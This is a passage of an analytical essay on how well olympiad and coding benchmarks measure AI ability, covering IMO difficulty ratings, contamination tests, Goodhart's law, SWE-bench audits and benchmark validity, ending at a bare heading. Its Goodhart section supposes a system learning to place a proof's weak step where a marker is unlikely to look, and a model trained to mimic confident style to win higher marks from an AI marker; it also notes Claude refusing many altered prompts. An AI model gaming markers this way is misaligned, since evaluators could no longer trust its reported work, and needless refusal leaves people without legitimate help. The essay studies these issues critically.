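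Burnham also judged the result more severely than he had said he would. Before the contest, he wrote that solving Problem 3 or 6 would be at least a leap forward in proof-writing. Afterwards, in Epoch AI's second article, he called the five solutions incremental progress. He had a decent reason, since he had said all along that everything would depend on the particular problems. Still, a forecast about problems rated 40 or more would have tested what he had in mind, and it would have been right.

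### Why the 2025 problems were a poor test

Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) rates problems in steps of 5 by how hard they are for well-trained students. A 5 is the easiest problem suitable for an IMO, a 25 is the middle of the scale, and a 40 is too hard to be anything but problem 3 or 6. Chen calls a 50 "brutal" and expects fewer than about five contestants to solve it.

The six problems of 2025 were rated 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50 for difficulty. An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Burnham found only one other year since 2000 with at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems rated 50. The gold-level systems solved every problem up to 25 and failed at 50, so their limit could have been almost anywhere in between. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 the year before, so the score couldn't show whether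 language models had caught up with it.

A simple model shows how much the choice of problems matters. Give each system an ability *a* on the same scale as the difficulty *d*, and suppose that its chance of solving a problem is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)/5))

A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. This rises to 73% if its ability is 5 points higher, and to 88% if it is 10 points higher. Adding up the chances for all six problems gives the number that the system should solve on average:

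| Difficulty ratings | Ability 30 | Ability 45 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 20, 25, 15, 15, 50 (the 2025 paper) | 4.5 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| 5, 10, 20, 25, 35, 40 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

The second set of ratings is invented but very close to Chen's ratings for 2019. On that paper, the same improvement in ability adds more than twice as many solved problems.

The weaker system has a 57% chance of getting the 2025 result, solving five problems and missing the very hard one, and the stronger system has a 71% chance. Someone who started with no idea which system had taken the test would therefore learn very little from that result. The weaker system has a 2% chance of full marks on the second paper and the stronger has a 63% chance, so full marks there would make her almost certain that the stronger system had taken it.

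The model is only an illustration. The 5 in the formula is a guess, and real systems don't have a single ability that applies equally to geometry and number theory. Researchers do fit more careful models of this kind to results from many benchmarks. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact ratings. If the last problem of 2025 should have been rated 45, the gain on that paper would be 0.9 problems instead of 0.7.

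Six problems are also a very small sample. Suppose they were drawn at random from a large pool of similar problems. The Wilson interval, a standard range for estimating a proportion from a few trials, would then put the share of the pool a system could solve at about 44% to 97% if it solved five of the six. The range would be 30% to 90% for four, the number DeepMind's systems solved in 2024, and 61% to 100% for all six. These ranges are rough, because the Jury chooses a mix of easy and hard problems instead of drawing them at random. But they overlap so much that the number of solved problems can't by itself show that AI improved from 2024 to 2025, though the stricter conditions of 2025 are better evidence that it did.

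### Problems that are hard for people and easy for machines

Chen warns that his ratings are personal opinion and ends his explanation of them with "Don't take them seriously." In *MOHS was a mistake* (vEnhance, 2024), he complains that the scale set off endless arguments among students, who are often badly wrong even about how many contestants solved a problem. *FAQs for Subjective Ratings (MOHs)*, by another rater who based his scale on Chen's, reports that his ratings came out 4.5 points below Chen's for problems he had solved, and on average 6.7 points above for problems he couldn't solve.

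The more serious difficulty for AI testing is that the ratings measure how hard problems are for teenagers. Chen gives a higher rating to a problem with a long, routine calculation because students run out of time or make mistakes. A computer has much less trouble with either. He also assumes that students know only certain theorems. He rates Problem 6 from 2007 at 50, assuming that students haven't met the combinatorial Nullstellensatz, a result that makes the problem far easier and that a language model has very probably read about.

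AI results don't follow the human order of difficulty either. In 2024, AlphaProof solved Problem 6, rated 40, but failed on Problem 5 (Turbo the snail), rated 35. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3, rated 25, in at least one of its MathArena runs. None of the public models that MathArena tested at the time solved Problem 1 (sunny lines), rated only 5.

### The medal as a unit

A medal depends on how hard humans find the problems even more directly than a MOHS rating does, because the Jury sets the cut-offs from the contestants' scores. Since 2000, the score needed for gold has ranged from 24 in 2021 to 35 in 2005 and 2025, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*. DeepMind's 28 points, a silver-medal score in 2024, would have earned gold in seven of the 26 contests from 2000 to 2025. The 30 points that Cline reported for DeepSeek V4 Flash were enough for gold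 in 2026 but would have earned silver in 2025.

Adjusting the gold cut-off each year is fair to contestants because they all struggle with the same problems. A low cut-off usually means a hard paper, and roughly the same share of contestants win gold each year. The adjustment doesn't work for machines. If a paper has two geometry problems that few contestants can finish by hand but that a program can solve by calculation, human scores and the gold cut-off both fall, and the program wins gold because people found its easiest problems hard. On a paper with two hard combinatorics problems, the program could lose more points than any drop in the cut-off would make up for.

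Medals also leave out information. A single point can separate silver from gold. Yet in 2026, a system with 35 points and one with 42 got the same medal, although the second had solved an extra problem. The six separate marks, along with some account of how hard each problem is for machines, give much more information.

### Converting a score into an IQ

A proposal from August 2026 replaces medals with IQ equivalents. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so any level of rarity can be converted to an IQ. About five Americans win an IMO gold medal each year, out of roughly 4.1 million born in a given year, or one in 820,000. This corresponds to an IQ of 171. An American gets a perfect score about once every two years, which corresponds to 177. By this reckoning, the AI systems with perfect scores in 2026 had a mathematical IQ of at least 177.

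The method gives inconsistent results because every country may send six contestants, whatever its size. A place on the American team corresponds to an IQ of 170. New Zealand has about 60,000 births a year, so a place on its team is a one-in-10,000 achievement and corresponds to an IQ of 156. An AI system that performs like a typical team member would therefore score 170 or 156, depending on which of the two teams the tester used.

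Counting winners also leaves out everyone who could have won but never trained for olympiads. If ten times as many Americans could win gold with the same coaching, the IQ figure for gold would drop from 171 to 163. Nobody has measured IQs this high in the ordinary way, because a test-maker who tries out a new IQ test on 2,000 people has only about a 0.3% chance of finding anyone above 170. The figures instead come from extending the bell curve far beyond the data.

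Even if these numbers were right for people, they would apply only to people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored too low for a medal when it attempted the 2025 problems by itself, but it solved five of them inside Huang and Yang's pipeline. This method would therefore give the same model different IQs depending on the software used with it.

The proposal has some merit because it needs no definition of intelligence, uses results that anyone can look up, and puts easier and harder contests on one scale. "One in 820,000" also means more to most readers than "35 out of 42". But these advantages all come from the rarity figure, and converting it to IQ only adds a suggestion that the system is equally exceptional at everything else. It is more accurate to report that seven of 666 contestants matched the score.

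### Reading the proofs

Burnham thinks the most interesting evidence is in the solutions. AlphaProof's greatest success in 2024 was Problem 6, which almost no contestant solved. It concerns functions that obey an unusual rule: for any two inputs, at least one of two equations must hold. People prove general facts about such a function and build on them. Early on, they show that it never gives the same output for two different inputs.

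AlphaProof applied the rule repeatedly and worked through the cases. Each use can split the argument in two, so ten uses could produce up to 1,024 cases, although many quickly end in a contradiction. Lean checked the proof, so it is valid, but none of the seven solutions in the organisers' marking guide resembled it. Burnham suspects that most mathematicians would expect this kind of casework to fail on most interesting problems.

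The language models' proofs in 2025 were more like a person's. Problem 3 that year is about functions f for which f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all positive whole numbers a and b. Setting b equal to a, the obvious first step, shows that f(a) divides a^a. Trying prime numbers next reveals most of the structure. OpenAI's and Google's systems both took this route, with small variations, as does Chen's solution. Burnham gives them little credit because obvious steps work well on this problem.

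The key step in the sunny-lines problem is to remove a line along a side, which leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape. Chen needs one sentence for this step, while the two AI systems proved it with paragraphs of algebra. Burnham's explanation is that language models have nothing like human spatial intuition and need extra working to compensate. This is a guess, since a written proof doesn't show how the system found it, but it would explain why the public models failed on such an easy problem.

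Neither system solved Problem 6 of 2025. The task is to place rectangular tiles on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The minimum is 2,112 tiles. The natural idea, leaving the diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048.

On a 4-by-4 grid, the natural idea of leaving the diagonal uncovered takes six tiles. Five are enough if the uncovered squares are the second in row one, the fourth in row two, the first in row three and the third in row four. A 2-by-2 tile then covers the middle, with four 1-by-2 tiles around it like the sails of a windmill. A contestant has to find this kind of pattern, extend it to the full grid and then prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. Burnham says the problem needs a lot of abstraction, creativity and depth at once, and that no language model found even the right number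 of tiles.

### Whether style is a fair test

Burnham admits that people mostly know a "grind it out" proof when they see one, which is not a precise definition. Readers did not always judge the 2025 proofs the same way. In the comments on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one reader called OpenAI's sunny-lines solution "very human" and found Google's less intuitive but much neater. Another doubted that Google's was neater overall but admired one of the steps. Burnham had said that the two systems handled the key reduction in logically similar ways.

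The IMO's markers don't deduct points for inelegant solutions, so a contestant who solves a geometry problem with three pages of coordinates gets the full 7 points if the calculation is right. It seems unfair to mark a machine down for using the same method, particularly when people avoid it mainly because it takes them too long. Someone with no spatial intuition who found an algebraic solution might even deserve some credit for ingenuity.

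Burnham wants to know what else the system can do, and for that the method matters. Working through cases succeeds when there are few enough of them, but many research problems have far too many. He has the same doubt about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Many people considered its famous move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 creative, but Burnham wonders whether it owed more to brute force than people realised. With a mathematical solution, readers can at least examine the steps.

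The fairest way to test a non-human solver for creativity is probably to choose problems that can't be solved without it. Nobody can try every arrangement of tiles on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares, so any system that solves that problem has found some structure in it, however strange its proof looks. Burnham points out that combinatorics problems are often like this, because their setups are unusual and they need relatively little background knowledge. A tester who chooses several such problems in advance doesn't have to decide afterwards whether a correct proof is creative enough.

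### What was new in 2025

Burnham credits the 2025 systems with one real achievement, reliability. Each system could submit only one proof per problem, and all five of its proofs earned full marks. A system with a 70% chance of proving each of five problems correctly would get all five right in only 17% of contests. For an even chance of getting all five right, it would need a success rate of about 87% on each.

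Public models were well short of this. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that GPT-5, released a few weeks after the contest, sometimes failed problems about as hard as the easier IMO ones, although it solved each at least once in four tries.

This kind of reliability is hard to train because there is no simple automatic check for a proof in ordinary language. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who wrote that progress on long proofs meant going beyond training with clear-cut rewards, and that the company had used general-purpose methods. Scientific American reports that the team wanted a model that could cope with ambiguity and nuance. The training matters more than the medal if it also works for legal arguments or medical advice, where people can likewise recognise good work that a program can't check.

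The score isn't enough to confirm this, though, because Harmonic's system solved the same five problems by writing formal proofs, which a program can check. A system may also make several attempts before submitting one proof, so any reliability is that of the whole system, including whatever chose the final proof.

There were also doubts about the marking. The coordinator quoted in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot, which is very different from the normal procedure. However, both companies published their proofs. The reader who compared the sunny-lines solutions also checked both systems' answers to Problems 4 and 5, and thought all of them would most likely get full marks, even though OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 repeated itself at length.

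Burnham's verdict is therefore right about difficulty but too broad as a summary. The 2025 IMO gave little information about how hard a problem AI could solve, but quite good information about how reliably the best systems could solve the easier problems.

### The harder paper of 2026

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of the 2026 problems as detailed as Burnham's. *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) contains solutions but no MOHS ratings. The contestants' scores suggest a more useful spread of difficulty than in 2025. The gold cut-off was six points lower. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad results, only two of the six British contestants solved Problem 2, while five solved Problem 5 and the sixth lost a single point on it.

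Problem 2 may be less informative about machines, because it is a geometry problem and language models can often replace the figure with equations. Problem 3 is more interesting. Two players, Liu Bang and Xiang Yu, share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu going first. The task is to find the largest share Liu can guarantee.

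With one mark each, Liu should divide the stick in the ratio 1:2, which guarantees him two-thirds. In general, each of his pieces should be twice as long as the one before. The difficulty is proving that if Liu cuts the stick in any other way, Xiang can always prevent him from getting more than this share.

Chen shows that the obvious strategy fails by giving a stick of five pieces for which every version of it falls short. In this strategy, which many people try, Xiang repeatedly takes the two longest pieces and either halves one or trims the longer to match the shorter. Chen's own proof compares whole groups of pieces. Liu's n marks make n + 1 pieces, which form 2^(n+1) possible groups, so many that two of them must have nearly the same total length. Xiang can lay these two groups side by side and cut each to match the other, which leaves Liu only a small advantage.

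This is much closer to what Burnham means by creativity than "do what is obvious". So the perfect scores of 2026 are probably better evidence of new ability than the gold-level scores of 2025, if the marking was sound. To find out how much better, someone would have to examine the AI proofs of Problems 3 and 6, as Burnham did with proofs the year before, and check whether the systems found an idea like Chen's or used a long argument that avoided it.

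## Checking for memorised answers, training to the test and faulty questions

A system's score can rise without the system getting better at mathematics. The answers may have been in its training data, its developers may have trained it so closely for one test that the gain doesn't carry over to other tests, or the questions may be faulty. Testers can check for all three, though some checks work much better than others.

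### How answers get into the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, which includes many olympiad problems. People post solutions within hours of each exam, and coaches collect them in books and notes. A model trained a year later may have dozens of solutions to each problem in its training data. Testers call the presence of test items or their solutions in training data *contamination*.

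The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. The projects' developers had already solved the tasks, so both the tasks and the solutions were online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 rounds. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID.

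Such knowledge can raise a score even if the model doesn't copy the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly specify. In its working, the model recalled that the software had gained this setting in about version 4.1.

New problems each year are the best protection against memorised answers. A system finalised before July 2026 can't have been trained on solutions to that year's IMO problems, but it may have been trained on similar problems.

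Problem 3 of 2026, in which two players cut up a stick, is new but can be solved with an old idea. Chen's proof relies on the pieces forming so many groups that two must have nearly the same total length. In Problem 1 of the 1972 IMO, the same idea proves that any ten different two-digit numbers include two separate groups with the same sum. Ten numbers form 1,023 groups, but no group can add up to more than 990, so two groups must have the same sum. Removing any numbers they share leaves two separate groups with equal sums.

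Good contestants know this technique too, so a model that applies it deserves the credit. Obscure papers are harder to deal with. If someone published most of a proof in a little-read journal in 1987, hardly any contestant will have seen it, but a language model may have been trained on it. The Jury can reject problems that its members recognise, but they can't know every paper. Only the developer can search the training data for similar problems, and a simple word search would miss one that puts the same mathematics in a different setting.

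### Altering the problems

Outsiders can test for memorisation by changing a problem. The tiling problem from 2025 uses a grid with 2,025 rows, and its answer is 2,112. The windmill pattern fits neatly because 2,025 is 45 squared. With 1,936 rows, or 44 squared, the same proof works but the answer becomes 2,021, so a system that has memorised only the original answer will fail. With 2,000 rows, the pattern no longer fits neatly and the proof needs more work, so even a system that has memorised the proof may fail.

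*MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple changes to a problem, which leave the original method working, from hard changes, which break it. A large drop in a model's score after a simple change is good evidence of memorisation, but a drop after a hard change may only mean that the new problem is harder.

The best-known early test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic (2024), put new names and numbers into primary-school word problems and sometimes added an irrelevant clause. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports drops in scores of more than 60%, but doesn't separate the two kinds of change. The added clauses caused most of the drop. When a problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, some models, now long out of date, subtracted five from the total.

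Later models can solve many altered olympiad problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench team altered 400 short-answer problems from past contests by renaming points, changing numbers, adding distracting details and sometimes recasting the whole problem. Every model did worse on the altered versions, so memory probably explains part of the scores on the originals, though some changes may also have made the problems harder. Google's gold-level Deep Think still solved 80.0% of the altered problems.

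The same team also found that some models scored much lower on unpublished proof problems than on public ones. Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad but only 11.1% on 18 new problems. It didn't respond to three of the new problems, which counted as zero, but leaving them out raises its score only to 13.3%. The new problems may have been harder, but Google's gold-level Deep Think dropped only from 69.0% to 61.1%, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain Grok's result. But Google had used this benchmark to guide Deep Think's development, so its score on the new problems may also be too high.

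### Changing the names or changing the problem

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) tested the two kinds of change separately. The study took 1,051 problems from the Putnam Competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, and made five altered versions of each. Four versions only rename the quantities, for example by calling a volume "surfacearea". The fifth changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. One original problem is to find the proportions that give a cylinder with a cone at each end the greatest volume for a fixed surface area. Its fifth version has a single cone, half as tall.

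These are the results for the three strongest of the 18 models in the main study:

| Model | Original problems | Worst result after renaming | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.8% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |

Renaming lowered these models' scores by at most 5.6 points, and rewriting lowered them by 13 to 15. But rewriting can also make a problem harder. The answer to the original cylinder problem is a simple ratio, while the answer to the new version is the root of a cubic equation. Hao and colleagues had an AI model compare the problems in each pair without labelling the original. It rated 487 of the rewritten problems harder and 27 easier. On the 537 pairs rated equally hard, the average score across all 18 models fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, which is about a sixth of the original score.

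In the same study, the models failed the rewritten versions of 57% of the problems they had solved, and the renamed versions of about 34%. These figures need more caution because some of the failures are due to chance. A model that solves a problem half the time will fail about half its retries even if the wording stays the same.

Newer models still have trouble with rewritten problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 30 on the 2026 IMO in Cline's test, solved about 43% of a sample of original Putnam problems but 20% of the rewritten ones, averaged over three runs. The researchers didn't adjust these figures for difficulty. Changing only the text seems to matter less for the best models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to AIME problems and found the leading models largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Models that anyone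 can download lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

None of these studies covers the systems with reported perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. Testers could alter that contest's six problems and give them to the same systems, as long as the systems haven't since trained on the solutions.

### Practice for the test

A learner driver can prepare for her test by memorising the examiner's usual route or by learning to judge traffic. Either will help her pass, but only learning to judge traffic will help her drive in another town.

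Olympiad training has the same two effects. A contestant who has solved 200 problems about unknown functions will immediately try setting b equal to a, which was the obvious first step on Problem 3 in 2025. This habit will help her with the next such problem, but probably not with a legal argument. She may also have learned to test her own claims and drop an approach that isn't working, which could help with both. An Olympiad score doesn't show how much of each a contestant or an AI system has learned.

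In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei said the ideas behind OpenAI's 2025 system had started coming together about six months earlier, with a final push in the couple of months before the contest. The team improved *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, for tasks whose results are hard to check. It also gave the model more time to reason and ran several agents in parallel, but wouldn't explain how the agents worked together. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu mentioned an internal test set, which Wei marked himself.

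Google DeepMind said it used new reinforcement-learning methods and data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. It also disclosed that it gave the system a collection of solutions and general hints. Luong and colleagues report that the company tested 170 internal systems on IMO-Bench's harder proof problems while working towards its gold-medal result.

Hsu told Sequoia Capital that there was "nothing that's very bespoke to IMO" in OpenAI's approach. This describes the methods, but says little about the data. A company can use a training method that works for any subject and still apply it mostly to olympiad problems, just as a coach can use a general memory technique to teach a single exam syllabus. The interviews don't reveal:

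- how many olympiad problems the training included, and what share of the total they made up
- what was in the internal test set, and how often the team used it to choose between versions
- whether the team adjusted the parallel agents to suit olympiad problems
- whether the training made the model better or worse at anything else.

Training a model heavily on olympiad problems would weaken the claim that its score shows progress in reasoning generally. The result would still be legitimate, since the human contestants practise too.

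### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. The usual modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen, and all four could affect a mathematics contest.

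*Regressional* Goodhart comes from choosing the highest score when scores are only partly due to ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. If Google's 170 systems had all had a true score of 60%, and luck had given their results a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would have been about 73%. The 2025 IMO score didn't have this bias because the contest problems played no part in choosing the system, which is a good reason to trust it more than the benchmark score.

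*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down for extreme ones. Contestants who have worked through more past problems are generally better at mathematics. But no contestant has read nearly every olympiad problem ever published, as a language model may have, so nobody can tell from human results whether the relationship still holds at that extreme.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when people raise the measure without affecting what it is supposed to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that longer answers may be better because they contain more information, but training a model to write longer answers may only add padding. Similarly, good contestants often write tidy, confident proofs, but training a model to copy that style might earn it higher marks from an AI marker without fixing any gaps in its arguments.

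*Adversarial* Goodhart happens when somebody deliberately games the measure. A company would be doing this if it secretly entered ten systems and announced only the best result. A system could also do it by learning to put the weak step of a proof where the marker is least likely to look.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against using these categories as diagnoses. Any of the four could inflate a score, so a critic who blames one needs evidence for it. The obvious check for regressional Goodhart is to retest the chosen system on new problems and see whether its score falls.

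### Evidence that training transfers

The best way to find out whether training transfers is to test models on tasks their developers couldn't have prepared for. Epoch AI has a benchmark of puzzles, similar to chess puzzles, from a game it doesn't name. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), AI systems have improved at these puzzles, although developers seem unlikely to have trained them on the game. On MirrorCode, where systems have to rebuild large software packages, they also do nearly as well in a programming language with few examples to learn from as in more common ones.

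Both results suggest that AI systems get better at more than the exact tasks they practise. But the puzzles probably resemble other games, and a rare programming language has a lot in common with popular ones. Epoch AI says it is less clear how well training transfers to tasks further from the training data, including tasks whose results are hard to check.

Wei told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's IMO system did even better on Putnam problems than on IMO problems in the company's internal tests. This is some evidence of transfer, but only to a similar contest, since the Putnam is also timed and requires written proofs. OpenAI also had yet to apply the new techniques to its other models.

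A more direct test would give the same model tasks unrelated to contests, such as answering legal questions and designing experiments, before and after its olympiad training. If it improved on those as well, the training must have taught it something general. Only the developer has both versions of the model, so outsiders can't run this test unless the company gives them access.

### Faulty questions in SWE-bench

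A faulty question can lower the score of a system that should have passed or raise the score of one that should have failed. OpenAI's two audits of programming benchmarks in 2026 found both kinds of error.

In SWE-bench Verified, a system reads a description of a software bug and changes the code to fix it, and hidden tests check the result. Three experts had reviewed each of the 500 tasks before the benchmark came out in 2024. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks.

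OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any problems they found. OpenAI reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task required a function called "get_annotation", but the description didn't include that name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

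The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It chose them because a strong model often failed them, and tasks with unfair tests are more likely to be in that group. About 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true rate for the whole benchmark could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have tests so lenient that wrong solutions pass, a fault that an audit of failures is likely to miss.

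The 82 faulty tasks also change what a high score means. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model that scored much higher would have passed some of them by luck or by using memorised information.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of the whole set, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This estimate is much closer to an overall error rate than the 59.4%, although nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks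 as closely.

The top score of 80.3% therefore looks suspicious. It means the system passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the system must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' count, the minimum is 56. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memory may explain others.

An outside programmer quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is roughly consistent with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that can be passed too easily.

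### How olympiad problems differ

The IMO has only six questions to check, and it checks them far more thoroughly. A committee compiles a shortlist, and leaders from more than a hundred countries study the problems before choosing the six. Several hundred strong contestants then attempt them, so a serious mistake would be hard to miss.

Human marking also prevents the most common fault found in the SWE-bench audits, tests so strict that they reject valid solutions, because a marker can accept a valid solution that nobody expected. AlphaProof's proof of Problem 6 in 2024 earned full marks, although it looked nothing like the official solutions.

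This protection doesn't extend to tests other people build from olympiad problems. Someone who translates a problem into Lean, changes its numbers or turns it into a short-answer question can introduce an error the Jury never saw. When Hao and colleagues rewrote the Putnam problems, 64 of the 1,051 new versions failed at least one round of checks and needed repairs. Large sets of original problems are also hard to keep free of errors. For example, Epoch AI had to correct FrontierMath in 2026.

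### Results that nobody publishes

Even if every test is sound, a company can mislead people by choosing which results to publish. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of beating the other on any of ten benchmarks. The first model will win at least three benchmarks about 95% of the time, so its developer can nearly always publish a table of three wins in which every number is correct.

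A company may also have good reasons to drop a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. But readers can't easily tell whether a company dropped a test because it was faulty or because a competitor was ahead. They can judge this better if the company publishes its evidence, as OpenAI did, or if others independently reach the same conclusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

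Independent testing removes much of the developer's choice about how a model is run. The Center for AI Safety, for example, runs every model on its dashboard with the same simple software, as described in its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But outsiders can only test models they have access to, so they could not test the gold-level systems of 2025.

For unreleased systems, the best remedy is probably advance registration, a fuller version of the declaration Myers called for. Medical journals have required registration for clinical trials since 2005, because researchers often left disappointing trials unpublished. The IMO is well suited to it, since everyone knows the date in advance and the problems stay secret until then. Before the first day, a company would publicly list the systems it was entering, the number of attempts each would get, the person or program choosing between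 them, and the markers. It would promise to publish every result by a fixed date. It could also post a digital fingerprint of each system, a short code calculated from the system's files. An auditor could later check that the files hadn't changed, without the company having to release them.

Registration would make it much harder to hide a failure, add attempts after a bad start or look for a more generous marker. A company could still enter ten systems, but everyone would know that the best result was one of ten. Registration wouldn't reveal what was in the training data or whether the system could do anything besides olympiad problems. A company that expected to do badly could also stay out, but readers would then have good reason to give less weight to any result it announced after the contest.

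## Comparing the score with other tests and combining them

A system that writes good olympiad proofs should also do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning, but it doesn't have to do equally well on tests of history or translation. If all its scores rise together, a tester can't assume that the olympiad measures mathematical reasoning in particular. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned these two comparisons into a formal check.

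### Which scores should agree

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several constructs, using several methods for each, and comparing the correlations. Suppose two schools each test mathematics and history with both a multiple-choice paper and an oral exam. These are invented correlations between the pupils' marks:

| Pair of exams | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different methods | 0.7 | 0.3 |
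| Different subjects, same method | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Different subjects, different methods | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At the first school, pupils who do well in one mathematics exam tend to do well in the other, whatever method each exam uses. At the second, the multiple-choice mathematics exam mostly identifies pupils who are good at multiple-choice exams. Strong agreement between tests of the same construct is *convergent* evidence that they measure it, and weaker agreement between tests of different constructs is *discriminant* evidence.

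*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes discriminant evidence more strictly, as a lack of correlation with unrelated measures. That seems too demanding, since some pupils work harder at every subject, and this alone would make marks in mathematics and history correlate. Campbell and Fiske required only that this correlation be weaker than the one between two mathematics exams.

A full design for the olympiad might test systems on mathematics and on legal argument, using long answers marked by people and short answers marked by a program. It would need many systems, because with only ten, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.05 to 0.9. With 53 systems, the range narrows to about 0.4 to 0.75, provided the systems are independent. Far fewer than 53 systems have had their IMO proofs marked in the same way, so researchers have to start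 with tests that are cheaper to run.

### A check on 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Seventeen test capabilities, which the researchers sorted into reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 test safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Where they could, the researchers took the labels from HELM, an earlier large study of benchmarks. They grouped most of the remaining benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured.

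Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks because their rankings of the models were unreliable. On four, the best model was hardly ahead of the middle one. On the other four, scores depended on whether models followed the answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, required a single-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north" for a route, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

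The researchers calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Capability tests with the same label agreed fairly well, but no better than those with different labels. For example, a reasoning test agreed with a knowledge test about as well as with another reasoning test. The average difference in agreement between same-label and different-label pairs was zero to two decimal places, excluding summarisation, which was an exception.

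They also used individual answers to fit two statistical models for each pair of benchmarks, one that gave every AI model a single ability and another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then tested how well each statistical model predicted answers they had held back, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests, so this measure also did not distinguish reasoning from knowledge.

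The method can separate two concepts when models differ on them. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, with an average correlation of −0.42. Using a separate ability for each kind improved the predictions by 0.062.

Models' scores on safety tests with the same label often correlated weakly or not at all. Scores on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, correlated better with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

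### The effect of answer format

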